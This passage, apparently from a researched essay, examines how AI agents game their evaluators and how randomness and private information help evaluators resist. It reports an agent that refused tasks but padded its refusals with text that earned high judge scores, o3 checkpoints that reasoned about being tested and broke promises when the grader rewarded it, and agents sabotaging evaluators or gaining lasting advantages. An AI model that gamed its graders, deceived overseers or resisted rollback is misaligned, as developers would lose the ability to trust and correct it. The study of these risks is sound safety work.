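| The same, with a rubric for each prompt | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4 billion, reasoning learned by practice alone | 85.1 | Rose, then fell |
| 4 billion, reasoning copied from the gold-standard judge | 85.9 | Kept rising |

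A judge's agreement on a fixed set of answers poorly predicted how well it would work in training. Among judges that didn't reason, larger ones generally raised the peak and delayed the fall, but none prevented the fall, and neither did adding a KL penalty.

The apparent success of the small judge with the copied reasoning was misleading. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 answers from an agent based on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and found the same trick throughout. When asked for a short essay on habits worth changing, for example, the agent refused and surrounded its refusal with text that led the judge to rate it highly. They rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions several times, sometimes specifically to target this trick, but the judge still failed to detect it.

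The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. In creative writing, the agent scored 89.6%, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and close behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. Another agent, trained by a judge that compared answers in pairs, learned a similar trick and scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts.

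The small judge probably copied the gold-standard judge's mistakes along with its judgment. In the notation *r = q + e*, the small judge's error *e* came to resemble the gold-standard judge's error, so an answer that exploited one judge also exploited the other. Judges that had never seen the gold-standard reasoning seem to have made different mistakes, and the gold-standard judge gave low scores to the agents trained with them. Checking a small evaluator against the stronger one it learned from may therefore miss the mistakes they share.

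Nothing in the study suggests that the agent understood its judge. It answered without reasoning first. Its gold-standard score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, as one would expect if it had found the trick by exploration.

### Reasoning about the grader

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, so researchers can read what they write about their evaluators. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI alignment blog, 2026) does this for part of the reinforcement learning that produced o3, before any safety training. It uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. In a tabletop game, a player metagames by using knowledge that the character wouldn't have. A model metagames when, while fixing a software bug, it considers whether hidden tests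 will run on its answer.

The share of alignment-test samples in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% over the training run, although the run included no alignment tasks. On capability tests, that share stayed at zero. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, because the rise also appeared in a scenario where the reasoning length barely changed.

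A model can metagame and still misjudge its grader. For instance, it may recognise that it is being tested on whether it refuses dangerous instructions, but conclude that the test rewards obedience. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes chains of thought in which the model guesses, several levels deep, what "they" would want it to think they want. Readers could interpret these passages almost any way they liked. As metagaming increased, the rate of successful reward hacking that Schoen and Nitishinskaya observed in the training tasks stayed very low.

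Safety training had mixed results. In a scenario about falsifying logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test where a high score would supposedly block the model's release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Even the improvement in the log scenario is hard to interpret, because the model may have learned to behave well for good reasons or may have stopped writing its metagaming down. In a sample of ChatGPT traffic, the reviewers confirmed metagaming in only about 0.03% of the model's turns.

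### Whose preferences the agent follows

A chain of thought can leave out what drives a model's behaviour, so Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues measured the behaviour itself in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour changes with its beliefs about what its grader rewards. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), points out that metagaming doesn't imply reward-seeking, since a model can think about its grader and then ignore it.

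When the grader and the developer prefer the same behavior, a reward-seeker behaves just like a model that does what its developer intends. To tell these two kinds of model apart, the researchers gave models false beliefs that the grader and the developer prefer different things. They did this by fine-tuning the models on invented news articles, company memos and academic papers, with about 4,600 documents for each party's preference. If they had put the beliefs in the prompt, a model might have disbelieved them or taken them for a test.

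In one such invented world, OpenAI's code grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer longer loops. A second copy of the same model learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party preferred and never showed a model acting on it, so there was no behaviour to imitate. The measure is the grader gap:

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and users want loops − rate when users want them and the grader wants loops

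A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the opposing party's. The test needs an opposing party because, in early trials that described only one party's preference, models inferred that the other parties shared it. A model that wrote comprehensions in those trials might therefore have been trying to please users rather than the grader.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from o3's training, again before safety training. They tested three points of coding style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law, which took 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint. On average over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the others, while the gaps between the other parties changed little. The model seems to have become more responsive to its grader in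 particular, not to authority in general.

They then replaced coding style with honesty. In this test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it needs the tool to complete the task. The documents told one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and told the other copy the opposite. These are the rates at which the model broke its promise:

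| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87% rate even before the fine-tuning, so the documents about finishing the task did not make it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour, even though in that version the leadership wanted the task finished. A developer who saw only the 9% rate would think the model was honest. A second test, about falsifying logs, showed the same pattern.

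Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models with known habits. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained a copy of gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks until it learned to cheat. When the models chose between comprehensions and loops in short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the cheating one. The same kind of training raised the gap for another model, Kimi K2.5, only from 2 points to 15. Højmark and colleagues also trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, but the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests.

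The researchers caution that the upward trend comes from one training run of one model family, and that most of the tests were short, simple programming tasks. They add that a party they didn't include might influence the model more than the grader does, and that the fine-tuning may have changed more than the models' beliefs. Their method can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the figures don't apply to the version of o3 that the public used.

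They also warned that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret, since the invented documents might not have worked. That warning applies to *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026), which tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not replicate the effect. Such training may not always produce reward-seeking, or the beliefs may not have taken hold firmly enough for it to show.

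### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Training runs might differ partly because some have more varied tasks than others. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study when reinforcement learning favours reward-seeking, and its hypothesis is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Most arguments about how training changes a model's traits have been qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition to help researchers compare and test these arguments. It quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning.

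Training on more kinds of task might favor reasoning about the grader over tricks that each work on only one kind. Suppose that an agent makes 100,000 attempts during training, split evenly among the kinds of task. On each kind, it tries a trick that works only there once in 100 attempts, and on any task it reasons about what the grader will reward once in 10,000. With ten kinds of task, each kind gets 10,000 attempts, so training can reinforce each trick 100 times but reasoning about the grader only 10 times. With 1,000 kinds, training can reinforce each trick only once, but reasoning about the grader still 10 times. The two counts are equal at 100 kinds, or at 1,000 if the agent reasons about the grader a tenth as often. The toy model in *Physics of RL* has a similar trade-off, in which greater variety can make up for reward-seeking being rarer at the start.

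The count assumes that reasoning about the grader works on every kind of task and that what the agent learns on one carries over to the others. It also leaves out the strategy of trying to do what the developer intends, which works across tasks too, so variety in the tasks should favour it over narrow tricks just as much. The two strategies earn the same reward until a grader rewards something the developer didn't intend, and then reasoning about the grader earns more. Developers often add variety to get rid of narrow tricks, but if the graders have errors, that variety may also help produce an agent that looks for them.

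### The "game over" claim

Bricman wrote that an agent able to simulate and game its evaluator is more capable than the evaluator, and called this an unambiguous game over. The argument has three premises, which Bricman didn't separate.

1. An agent that can simulate its evaluator can find work that games it.
2. An agent that games its evaluator is more capable than the evaluator.
3. A more capable agent can use the opening to secure a lasting advantage, which nobody will be able to undo.

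The first premise fails for a sound proof checker, which has no wrong verdicts to find. An evaluator that makes some choices at random can also limit gaming, even by an agent that knows it completely. The premise is more plausible for reward models and AI judges, which do make errors an agent could find. Even then, the agent's model of the evaluator has to be accurate. During o3's training, reasoning about graders became much more common while successful reward hacking stayed rare.

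The second premise is true by definition, because Bricman defined an evaluator's capability as its ability to avoid being gamed. The third premise needs capability in the ordinary sense, including the ability to plan and to act outside the task. Liu and colleagues' experiment shows how much the two can differ. An agent with 8 billion parameters gamed a judge about 15 times its size, but it did nothing more than refuse to write essays. In best-of-*n* sampling, an agent that learns nothing can game its evaluator. Neither agent was in a position to secure a lasting advantage.

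An agent that games its evaluator by understanding it is more worrying, but its motives matter. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that AIs that want to do well by the measures used in training are easier to defend against early on than schemers, which behave well in order to gain power later. A reward-seeker cares only about the reward for its current actions, so separate copies generally have no common goal, and many might be fairly easy to satisfy. But Redwood's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward for the current task is only one of several plausible motives of this kind, and that these motives carry different risks. Redwood also expects AIs of this kind to pose an enormous risk of loss of control once they are wildly superhuman. The third premise is therefore much stronger for such systems than for any agent in these experiments.

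Developers can also undo a lead by restoring an earlier version of the agent. OpenAI began to roll back its flattering version of GPT-4o three days after completing the release. Bricman considered having the evaluator call for a rollback, but noted that this raises the question of whether the agent would accept correction. A rollback requires a saved copy from before the problem began, and it can't reverse anything the agent has already done in the outside world. The o3 results suggest that an earlier copy could be a real improvement, since the early checkpoint's honesty depended much less on its grader. But if the developer resumed the same training with the same grader, the problem would probably return.

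Someone has to notice the problem before any rollback. In Liu and colleagues' study, the stronger judge missed the trick, and people found it by reading the answers. Debate would have a second AI point it out. Reward-seeking is harder to notice because the agent behaves well wherever it expects a grader to look. It may also be harder to train away. Højmark and colleagues argue that punishing misbehaviour may only teach the agent what graders want in that setting.

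Retraining the evaluator creates a different problem. In an oversight league, the evaluator learns partly from the agent's work, so the agent influences what the evaluator learns. This can do damage even if the agent doesn't intend it. Suppose Liu and colleagues had retrained their small judge on the agent's latest answers, using scores from the gold-standard judge. The gold-standard judge rated the refusals highly, so retraining would have reinforced the small judge's high ratings of them. Scores from people who had read the answers would have taught it to rate the refusals low.

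An agent might also do this on purpose. Bricman granted that a sufficiently aware agent could sabotage the evaluator through the training signals they share, but expected a strong evaluator to leave it too few resources to succeed. That reply is circular, because the evaluator's lead is supposed to protect the data that maintain it. If the agent gets ahead even briefly, the evaluator may then learn from data the agent has shaped. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, published by Apollo Research in October 2026, offers some evidence that models can think along these lines, although shaping one's own future behaviour is not the same as corrupting an evaluator.

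"Game over" is therefore most plausible when the agent understands its evaluator, shapes the data the evaluator learns from, and faces no check from outside the league. A developer who keeps some labels that neither player can affect could notice that the evaluator was falling behind and still be able to retrain it.

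## Randomness: holding a player that knows the evaluator completely

An agent with a perfect copy of a fixed reward model can try every answer on the copy and submit only what will score well. The copy helps much less if the evaluator makes random choices as it works. The agent can still work out everything the evaluator might do and how likely each possibility is, but it has to submit its work before the evaluator makes those choices.

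### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin at the same moment. Suppose the agent wins if the sides match and the evaluator wins if they differ. The agent's payoffs are:

| | Evaluator shows heads | Evaluator shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent shows heads | 1 | −1 |
| Agent shows tails | −1 | 1 |

An evaluator that follows a fixed rule loses every round to an agent with a copy of the rule. A more complicated rule doesn't help. If the evaluator ran a huge neural network on the history of the game, the agent would run the same network and match its output. But if the evaluator flips a fair coin, the agent earns ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0 on average whether it picks heads or tails. This is the value of the game, and a cleverer agent can't earn a higher average against the coin.

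The agent can know the evaluator's whole program and still not know how the next coin flip will land, because the program contains the instruction to flip but not the result. Running its own copy a million times would show the agent that about half the flips land heads, but wouldn't help it guess the next one.

In practice, software usually gets its random numbers from a generator, a program that expands a short starting number, called the seed, into a long stream. An agent that knows the seed can predict every check. Reusing the same randomly chosen test cases throughout training also weakens the protection, because training will reinforce whatever passes those cases. Retries weaken it too, because an agent that may resubmit until it passes will eventually get bad work through. If a check catches bad work nine times in ten, this takes ten attempts on average.

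### How often an evaluator has to check

An evaluator that can't afford to check everything can check at random and punish what it catches. Game theorists call this an inspection game. Von Stengel (2014) lists arms control, tax audits and fare evasion among the applications. Let *g* be what the agent gains by cheating if nobody checks, and *L* what it loses if the evaluator catches it, both compared with doing honest work. If the evaluator checks with probability *p*, cheating earns the agent on average

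(1 − *p*)*g* − *pL*

This is negative when *p* is greater than *g*/(*g* + *L*). With *g* = 1 and *L* = 9, the threshold is 1/10, so if the evaluator checks slightly more than 10% of the work, the agent does better on average by being honest, even if it knows the exact rate.

The evaluator does better if it fixes its checking rate in advance. Suppose it loses 1 point for each check and 20 for each fake that gets through, but nothing extra for a fake it catches. If neither side commits to a strategy, then in the only equilibrium the evaluator checks 10% of the time and the agent cheats 5% of the time. At that rate of cheating, the evaluator loses 0.05 × 20 = 1 point on average by skipping a check, the same as by making it, so it has no reason to check more. Its average loss is 1 point per piece of work. If it instead commits to checking 11% of the time, the agent's best response is never to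 cheat, and the average loss falls to 0.11. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) calls this leadership, in which the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. An AI evaluator can commit easily, since its developer can write the rate into the training code.

All of this assumes that the evaluator's checks are always right. If a check catches only half of all fakes, the evaluator has to check 20% of the work instead of 10%. If it catches fewer than one in ten, even checking everything won't deter the agent. False alarms matter too, because they punish honest work. If a check catches half of all fakes but also flags 40% of good work, the evaluator has to check 71% of the work.

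The penalty also has to affect what the agent learns. Some training code clips extreme rewards to keep learning stable. If clipping reduced the loss from 9 to 1, the threshold checking rate would rise from 10% to 50%. A small sample of attempts can also miss a large penalty. At a checking rate of 12%, cheating loses 0.2 per attempt on average, but 28% of all runs of ten cheats would include no check. An algorithm trained on only one of those runs would reinforce cheating.

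Outside training, an agent may have more to gain from cheating than any penalty could take away. If one successful cheat is worth a thousand times the loss from getting caught, the evaluator has to check more than 99.9% of the work to deter it. Bricman's fifth assumption was that one opening could give the agent a lasting advantage. Random checks are a poor defence against that, because they work by making cheating unprofitable, and at a 10% rate they would miss nine attempts in ten.

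### Checking a matrix product

Coin flips can also greatly reduce the computation needed for a single check. Multiplying two matrices, or grids of numbers, with 10,000 rows and columns each takes a trillion (10,000³) steps by the method taught in schools, counting one multiplication and one addition as a step. In 1977, the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check the product without redoing the multiplication.

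Suppose an agent claims that *C* is the product of *A* and *B*.

1. The evaluator flips 10,000 coins and writes the results as a column *r* of zeros and ones.
2. It multiplies *B* by *r*, then multiplies *A* by the result.
3. It multiplies *C* by *r*.
4. It accepts the round if the two answers agree.

If *C* is right, the answers always agree, so completeness is perfect. If *C* is wrong, they may still agree by chance. *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products* (Chen, 2026) gives an example in which the error, *AB* − *C*, has the rows (1, −1) and (0, 0). The column (1, 1) misses the error because 1 and −1 cancel, but (1, 0) catches it. Two of the four possible columns catch the error.

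If a product is wrong, the difference between it and the true product has at least one nonzero entry. With all the other coins fixed, changing the coin that multiplies that entry from 0 to 1 changes the result for that row by the value of the entry, so at most one of the two settings can give zero. Any wrong product therefore passes a round with probability at most 1/2, and passes 20 independent rounds with probability at most 1/1,048,576. Each round takes three multiplications of a matrix by a column, or 300 million steps. Twenty rounds take 6 billion steps, less than a hundredth of the original trillion.

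The bound holds against an agent of any ability, provided the agent commits to *C* before the evaluator flips its coins. If the agent knew all 20 columns in advance, it could easily cheat. A row of errors goes undetected if it satisfies one equation for each column, and because a row has 10,000 entries, many nonzero rows satisfy all 20 equations. The agent could add one of these to any row of *C* and pass every round.

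A checker without coins probably can't match Freivalds' check, which takes on the order of *n*² steps for matrices with *n* rows. Chen proves, assuming exact arithmetic on real numbers, that any deterministic checker that is right on every input needs at least on the order of *n*^ω steps, which is essentially as many as multiplying the matrices takes. In November 2026, OpenAI released a preprint with a proof that ω is exactly 9/4, but a computer has checked only part of it (Maier 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). If the proof holds, the advantage from coins is permanent but grows slowly. At *n* = 10,000, *n*^(9/4) is only ten times *n*², ignoring constant factors.

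Someone who rents computing power to run a language model can use the same idea to check the provider's arithmetic. *Maverick* (2026) uses whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime and draws the entries of *r* from the full range. The chance of missing an error in one round is then at most one divided by the size of the range, so a single round can be enough. But *Maverick* also points out that checking the product of a matrix and a single column this way takes about as much work as computing it.

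### What a conversation can prove

Freivalds' check works for one kind of claim. The theory of interactive proofs is about which claims an evaluator could check if it could question the agent. The agent, called the prover, has unlimited computing power and may lie. The evaluator, called the verifier, must finish in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The proof must be complete and sound, though each guarantee may have a small chance of error.

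If the verifier uses no randomness, it gains nothing by questioning the prover instead of reading a written proof. A prover that knows the verifier can predict every question and write out the whole conversation in advance. The verifier can then read the transcript, confirm that it would have asked those questions, and accept or reject the claim. The transcript is therefore a written proof, so such a verifier can check exactly the claims that have short written proofs a computer can check quickly, a class called NP.

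An evaluator that flips coins can check claims whose written proofs might be far too long to read. Suppose *g*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + 2*y* + *xy*, and the agent claims that the four values of *g* with *x* and *y* each set to 0 or 1 add up to 8. They are actually 0, 1, 2 and 4, which add up to 7. The evaluator first asks for the total over *y*, with *x* left as an unknown. The correct answer is 3*x* + 2, which is 2 when *x* = 0 and 5 when *x* = 1. These add up to 7, which would expose the lie, so the agent has to send something else, such as 4*x* + 2, which gives 2 and 6 and adds up to 8.

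The evaluator then picks a random value for *x*, say 10. The agent's formula gives 42, so the agent has to defend the claim that *g*(10, 0) + *g*(10, 1) = 42. The true total is 10 + 22 = 32. The false formula and the correct one are different straight lines that cross at most once, so the agent avoids having to defend a false total only if the evaluator picks the point where they cross.

The evaluator could have added up the four values itself with two unknowns, but 100 unknowns give 2¹⁰⁰ values, too many for any computer to add. Each round of questioning replaces one unknown with a random number, so after 100 rounds the evaluator has to calculate *g* only once. If the agent lies at the start, it has to keep lying, unless it gets lucky, until it reaches a claim the evaluator can check directly.

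Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed this method, and in 1990 Adi Shamir extended it to every problem in PSPACE, meaning those solvable with a moderate amount of memory. The theorem, which Fortnow restates in *Open No More* (2026), is written IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of claims that interactive proofs can establish. Complexity theorists expect PSPACE to be much larger than NP. It includes the question of who wins from a given position in Geography. An evaluator that could never work out the answer could still check it by questioning a sufficiently powerful agent. (A second AI that argues against the first offers another route to PSPACE.)

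Fortnow also reports OpenAI's October 2026 proof that a computer with very little memory can solve the same problems without coins as with them. That result applies to a computer working alone, whereas in an interactive proof, coins prevent the prover from preparing for the next question.

Some tests work only if the evaluator keeps its coin flips secret. Suppose a colour-blind evaluator holds two balls, and an agent claims that they are different colours. The evaluator puts them behind its back, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether it swapped them. If the balls are identical, the agent can only guess, and it has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. But an agent that saw the coin could answer correctly every time without looking at the balls.

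In 1986, Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed how to convert any interactive proof with secret coin flips into one in which the verifier reveals each flip as soon as it makes it, so for mathematical claims the verifier loses nothing by revealing its flips. The proof about *g* already works this way, since the evaluator announces the random value of *x*. The evaluator can therefore be completely transparent, as long as the agent sees each flip only after committing to its previous answer.

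IP = PSPACE places no limit on how much work an honest prover must do, and proving who wins a large game of Geography could take longer than any computer could run. The claim must also have an exact mathematical form, and nobody knows how to write "this essay is good" as a sum over zeros and ones.

### Running short of coins

An evaluator that checks millions of answers needs many coin flips. Budinich and Fortnow (2011), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, studied what happens when a player has too few. Suppose the evaluator has 80 coin flips to cover 100 rounds. An agent that knows the evaluator's program can list all 2⁸⁰ sequences of moves that the flips could produce. In each round it bets on the move that appears in most of the remaining sequences, then crosses out the sequences that don't match the evaluator's actual move. It either wins the round or eliminates at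 least half of the list. Its average payoff is at least 0.2 per round, which means winning about 60 rounds in 100.

Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015), in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, extended this to every two-player zero-sum game that needs randomness. They measure randomness by entropy, with a fair coin flip counting as one bit. In any equilibrium of the repeated game, each player needs at least as much entropy per round as its minimum in a single-round equilibrium. In the earlier game of checking citations or arithmetic, the evaluator chooses between the two checks with probabilities of two-thirds and one-third. Each choice has an entropy of about 0.92 bits, so 1,000 rounds require about 920 bits. If the evaluator falls short by a fixed fraction, an agent with enough computing power can gain a fixed amount per round.

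The result changes if the players' interests partly coincide. Hubáček and colleagues give an example in which two players cooperate until the last round, when each flips one coin. If either stops cooperating early, the other punishes it for the rest of the game. One coin each is enough for a game of any length, because the threat of punishment, instead of randomness, keeps the players from deviating in the earlier rounds. But the threat works only if each player notices when the other breaks the agreement, and an evaluator doesn't notice a successful fake.

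An agent may need an enormous amount of computation to exploit a shortage of coins. In the 100-round example, the list starts with more than a trillion trillion sequences. Cryptography relies on this kind of difficulty in one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If they exist, a generator can stretch a short random seed into a long stream that no polynomial-time program can tell from real coin flips. Budinich and Fortnow proved that, in that case, players limited to polynomial time can come very close to equilibrium in repeated matching pennies with few coins. Hubáček and colleagues proved that if one-way functions don't exist, a polynomial-time agent can gain a noticeable advantage whenever the evaluator's supply of coins grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

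Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also settle whether P equals NP, which Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) ranks as the biggest open problem in mathematics. An evaluator that relies on a short seed therefore assumes that the agent can't break its generator, and this assumption is riskier the better the agent is at mathematics. The evaluator seldom needs to make it, because ordinary processors can produce random bits from physical noise.

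Ben-Porath asked in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1991, published in a journal in 1993) how much larger a machine has to be to exploit a smaller one. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states. Its current state determines its move, and that state and the opponent's move together determine the next state. Each player may choose its automaton at random before the game, and the two machines then play forever without further randomness.

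Suppose the smaller machine has *n* states and the larger one has *Q*(*n*). Ben-Porath proved that if ln *Q*(*n*)/*n* approaches zero as *n* grows, the value of the repeated game approaches the value of a single round. A larger machine with *n*² or even *n*¹⁰ states therefore gains almost nothing when *n* is large. But with more than about *e*^(*cn* ln *n*) states, for some constant *c*, the larger machine can identify its opponent from its moves and then respond perfectly, which in matching pennies means winning every round from then on.

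The smaller machine defends itself by drawing *n* random moves at the start and repeating them in a cycle. If *n* is 1,000, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible cycles in matching pennies, and an opponent needs a vast number of states to remember which one it is facing. But a computer with *m* bits of memory has 2^*m* states, so an agent needs little more than 1,000 bits to record the cycle and replay it. Ben-Porath's theorem therefore gives little assurance to an evaluator that draws its checks once and reuses them. The evaluator should instead use new random bits for every check.

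### Errors that coins leave in place

Choosing at random which answers to check keeps the player from predicting the choice, but it doesn't improve the judgment that follows. Liu and colleagues' judge gave high scores to refusals surrounded by flattering text, and it would have done the same if a coin had decided which answers it read. Adding random noise to its scores wouldn't have helped either. Training raises the average score, and if the noise averages zero, that average is still *q* + *e*, the real quality plus the judge's error.

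Choosing a judge at random can help if the judges make different mistakes. If only one of ten judges makes a particular error, it adds a tenth as much to the agent's average score as it would if that judge scored everything, but an error that all ten share adds the full amount. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the same trick worked on three different judges, so picking among them at random would not have removed the reward for it.

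Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, replace the perfect verifier of the classical theory with a person who sometimes gets even simple checks wrong. In their example, an organiser checks a conference schedule for conflicts. If the schedule breaks at least one of its *J* requirements, checking one at random finds a violation with probability at least 1/*J*, however the AI defends the schedule. More checks make a bad schedule less likely to pass, but they also give the person more chances to reject a good one by mistake. Someone who gets each check right 99% of the time would accept a good schedule after 20 checks about 82% of the time. At 95% accuracy per check, that falls to about 36%.

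Smaller checks may help, because people make fewer mistakes on them. In an example by Zhang and colleagues that checks a matrix product under assumed levels of mental effort, five rounds of random checking meet their targets for both kinds of error, while multiplying the matrices directly with the same total effort does not. Their guarantee assumes we know how often a check would pass a false claim and how often the person carries it out incorrectly. For a schedule, we can get the first rate by counting the requirements. For an essay or medical advice, someone would have to find out how often a convincing falsehood passes the check, and the agent's training would be pushing that rate up.

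## Private information: ground truth and sight of the agent's internals

Random checks keep the agent from predicting what the evaluator will check, but they don't correct the evaluator's mistakes. To correct them, the evaluator needs outside information, which gives it an advantage if the agent lacks that information while working. Training the agent on the resulting scores gives it some of that information.

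| What the evaluator has | Example | How long the advantage lasts in training |
|---|---|---|
| Labels known in advance | The answers to a set of exam questions | Until the agent memorises the answers, though new questions renew it |
| Outcomes seen later | Whether a forecast came true | Indefinitely, unless the agent can influence the outcome or the record of it |
| Hidden tests | Test cases that the agent never sees | For a limited number of scores, because each one reveals a little |
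| Access to internals | A lie detector that reads the network's activity | Anywhere from no time at all to a whole short training run, in experiments so far |

### Labels and the robust grader

An evaluator with an answer key needs no judgment of its own, but each score reveals part of the key to the agent. On a true-or-false question, a single score reveals the answer. The agent may have learned something useful, but the evaluator can no longer use that question to test what the agent knows. Labels are also scarcest where evaluators most need help. Medical advice, for example, needs a reward model because good advice is expensive to label.

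Stephen McAleer, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, proposed in 2025 using labels from tasks that have them to build a grader for tasks that don't. McAleer couldn't give the talk, *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, so Brown (2025) presented the slides and pointed out where he disagreed with them. The proposal has three steps.

1. A generator produces work meant to fool a discriminator, which has to tell reward hacking from honest work.
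2. Ground truth settles whether the discriminator got it right. The generator learns from its successes and the discriminator from its mistakes.
3. The discriminator then grades other agents throughout their reinforcement learning, and monitors them in use.

The first two steps form a zero-sum game, in which the discriminator tries to minimise its error rate against the worst generator:

min over *D* of max over *G* of (share of *G*'s work that *D* misjudges)

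The value of this game could be high, so a good generator might fool even a perfectly trained discriminator 30% of the time.

McAleer wanted this to use as much computing power as needed to keep up with the agents. He argued that a little alignment training at the end may teach an agent to behave well only on tasks that resemble that training.

The weakness Brown described is that the discriminator may become very robust on tasks with ground truth, such as programming problems with reliable tests, but remain unreliable on others. On those other tasks it is again a fixed evaluator with unknown errors, and training will push the agent toward them. The game gives no reason to expect the robustness to transfer, though Brown still called the approach promising.

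Brown and McAleer disagreed about whether the grader has to be this strong. McAleer thought small, trustworthy models were unlikely to work as monitors at scale, because reasoning models would eventually outsmart them. Brown accepted the concern but thought a weaker model might still manage, because monitoring is the easier task. Checking a factorisation is easier than producing one, and the same may be true of much computer code, but it is less obvious for persuasive writing. A stronger monitor isn't always enough either, since Liu and colleagues' agent fooled a much larger judge. There is probably no general answer, because how much easier it is to check for an error than to hide one depends on the kind of work.

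### A critic that chooses what to check

Ground truth is often available but takes a lot of work to obtain. Checking every claim in a biography against Wikipedia takes many look-ups, and no finite set of tests covers every input to a program. *RLAC* (2025) trains a critic to choose what to check. The generator writes a biography or a program, and the critic predicts one likely flaw in it, such as a wrong birth date or an input that the code mishandles. An external validator checks only for that flaw. If the flaw is real, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed.

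Let *R*(*a*, *c*) be 1 if the work *a* meets requirement *c*, and 0 if it doesn't. The work meets every requirement exactly when the minimum of *R*(*a*, *c*) over all *c* is 1. If a critic always found the requirement with the lowest *R*, checking that one requirement would be as good as checking them all. If one citation in 100 is invented, a critic that picks it out half the time is as likely to find it as 50 random look-ups. The evaluator doesn't have to trust the critic, because the validator rejects false accusations. The worst a critic can do is let bad work through.

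For the biographies, the researchers trained on 120 people and tested on 50 others. These are the results for eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba:

| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Factual precision | Checks used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.51 | 11.97 | 0.653 | – |
| Fixed reward model | 23.31 | 8.92 | 0.723 | – |
| Every fact checked | 25.10 | 3.84 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
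| Critic chooses the fact | 24.33 | 3.03 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

The critic cut the number of checks by a factor of 5.7, and by 4.4 for four-sentence biographies. On programming benchmarks, the method averaged 53.2 and 56.6 with two starting models, compared with 52.3 and 55.9 for training that ran a full set of tests. It ran 192,000 tests instead of 7.86 million. Much of that saving came from training on 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000. Per problem, it ran a little over a quarter as many tests.

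Two variations show where the advantage came from. When the researchers replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, a smaller model's precision fell to 0.607, below the 0.619 it had before training. When they kept the validator but froze the critic, precision reached 0.825, slightly above the full method's 0.817, but the model had learned to say less. It gave 17.8 correct facts per biography, against 21.6 with the full method and 19.6 before training. In programming, the share of a frozen critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while a critic that kept training stayed above 39%. So a critic becomes less effective if it stops learning. The validator doesn't have this problem, because even an agent that learned all of Wikipedia would pass every check by writing accurate biographies.

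But the validator checks only whether stated facts are true, not whether the biography leaves out something important. The model trained with the frozen critic exploited that gap.

### Outcomes and hidden tests

An agent that forecasts next month's sales can't copy the answer, because nobody has it yet. Scores based on outcomes therefore stay informative however long training goes on, as long as the agent can't affect what it predicts. For example, an agent rewarded for correctly forecasting when it will finish a project could name a late date and work slowly. Outcomes also take time to arrive, and the evaluator has to rely on something else until they do. If Bricman is right that a single opening can be catastrophic, some outcomes will arrive too late to be useful.

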